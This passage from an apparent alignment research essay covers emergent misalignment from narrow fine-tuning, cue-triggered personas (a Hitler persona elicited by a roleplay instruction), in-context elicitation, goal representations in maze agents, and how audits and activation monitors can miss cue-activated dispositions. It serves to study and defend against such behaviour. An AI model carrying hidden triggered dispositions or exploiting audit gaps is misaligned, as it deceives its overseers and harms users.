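The fourth row complicates the original control, in which asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose seemed to prevent misalignment. In GPT-4.1, misalignment returned when the prompt mentioned preparing material for a class, though GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%). In the third row, further training greatly reduced misalignment even with the cue present, so mitigation can do more than hide a disposition.

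Another mitigation, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that explains or excuses the bad behaviour, which makes the model less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained model nearly always gave its name as Hitler when it received that instruction and almost never did otherwise, though even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

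*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the internal activity it produces is more similar to that produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the prompts' texts did.

Context can also bring out misalignment without any change to the weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a prompt containing eight examples of harmful advice, presented as demonstrations of how to answer, led to misaligned answers to other questions about 32% to 34% of the time. When the same content was presented as documents, the rate was about 1%. Vetter and colleagues similarly found that training on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on question-and-answer pairs based on them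 changed the models' behaviour. The disposition seems to concern how the model answers in its own role more than which subjects it has read about.

Explaining these results does not require a separate disposition for each task. The standard questions have nothing to do with Python, yet a Python format leads to misaligned answers to many of them. In the formula above, the disposition (u) affects answers on many subjects, although only a narrow range of contexts activates it (g).

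### From a disposition to an objective

A tendency to give malicious answers is not by itself a mesa-objective, because it doesn't require any search. A model imitating a villain can suggest robbing a bank simply because a villain would say that. Steering with the toxic persona did produce answers in the style of a comically evil character.

The usual measurements can't distinguish these possibilities. Judges score answers to short questions, and those answers reveal at most a behavioural objective. In Domingues and colleagues' test, an answer counts as "deception" if it conflicts with a reference answer or known fact, even without a plan to mislead anyone. A persona could still include an objective if the model reuses its machinery for predicting people's choices, but the experiments don't settle whether this happens.

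Mini and colleagues' maze experiments come closer to identifying a goal inside a network. They found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer track the position of the cheese. Replacing these channels' activity with their activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's most likely move at a fork in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activation values often sent the network to a place the researchers had chosen.

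Even this shows only that the network represents a target. It could follow a rule such as "move towards the marked place" without comparing routes. A comparable experiment on a language model would give it several ways to reach a harmful outcome and block the one it usually takes. If the model found another way, and editing its representation of the outcome changed which plan it chose, that would be good evidence of an objective. Imitation would be the better explanation if the model only went on making villainous remarks.

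### Auditing task by task

How much auditors can learn about other tasks by testing one depends on what the tasks share. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of all questions, whatever the task. Twenty questions about any one task would then produce at least one harmful answer with a probability of about 99%. If each task instead has its own aim, clean results on 19 tasks are almost no evidence about the twentieth, and auditors have to test every task.

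If a cue activates the disposition, testing more tasks may not reveal it. Suppose the cue occurs in one in 1,000 prompts, and the model gives a harmful answer to 25% of the prompts that contain it. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would miss the problem 78% of the time, but a test of 20 prompts containing the cue would reveal it 99.7% of the time. Auditors therefore need to know what was in the training data, including any inoculation prompts, so they can build tests that resemble it.

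If a model uses the same planner for many tasks, good planning in one task is a warning that it could competently pursue an undetected wrong aim in others, even if its aims differ between tasks. A test of planning in one task gives little information about the others if the model learned separate skills for each.

Monitoring internal features could supplement these tests. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared on the standard questions. But a monitor for one persona could miss models whose main problem is sarcasm or discrimination, so auditors still need separate tests for different kinds of behaviour.

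Dividing a system into bounded services makes it easier to list the tasks that need testing. But if all the services start from one pretrained model, fine-tuning one service on even a small amount of bad data can affect its answers far outside its task. Auditors should also test each service on questions it was never meant to answer, and test again if developers later merge the services into one model.
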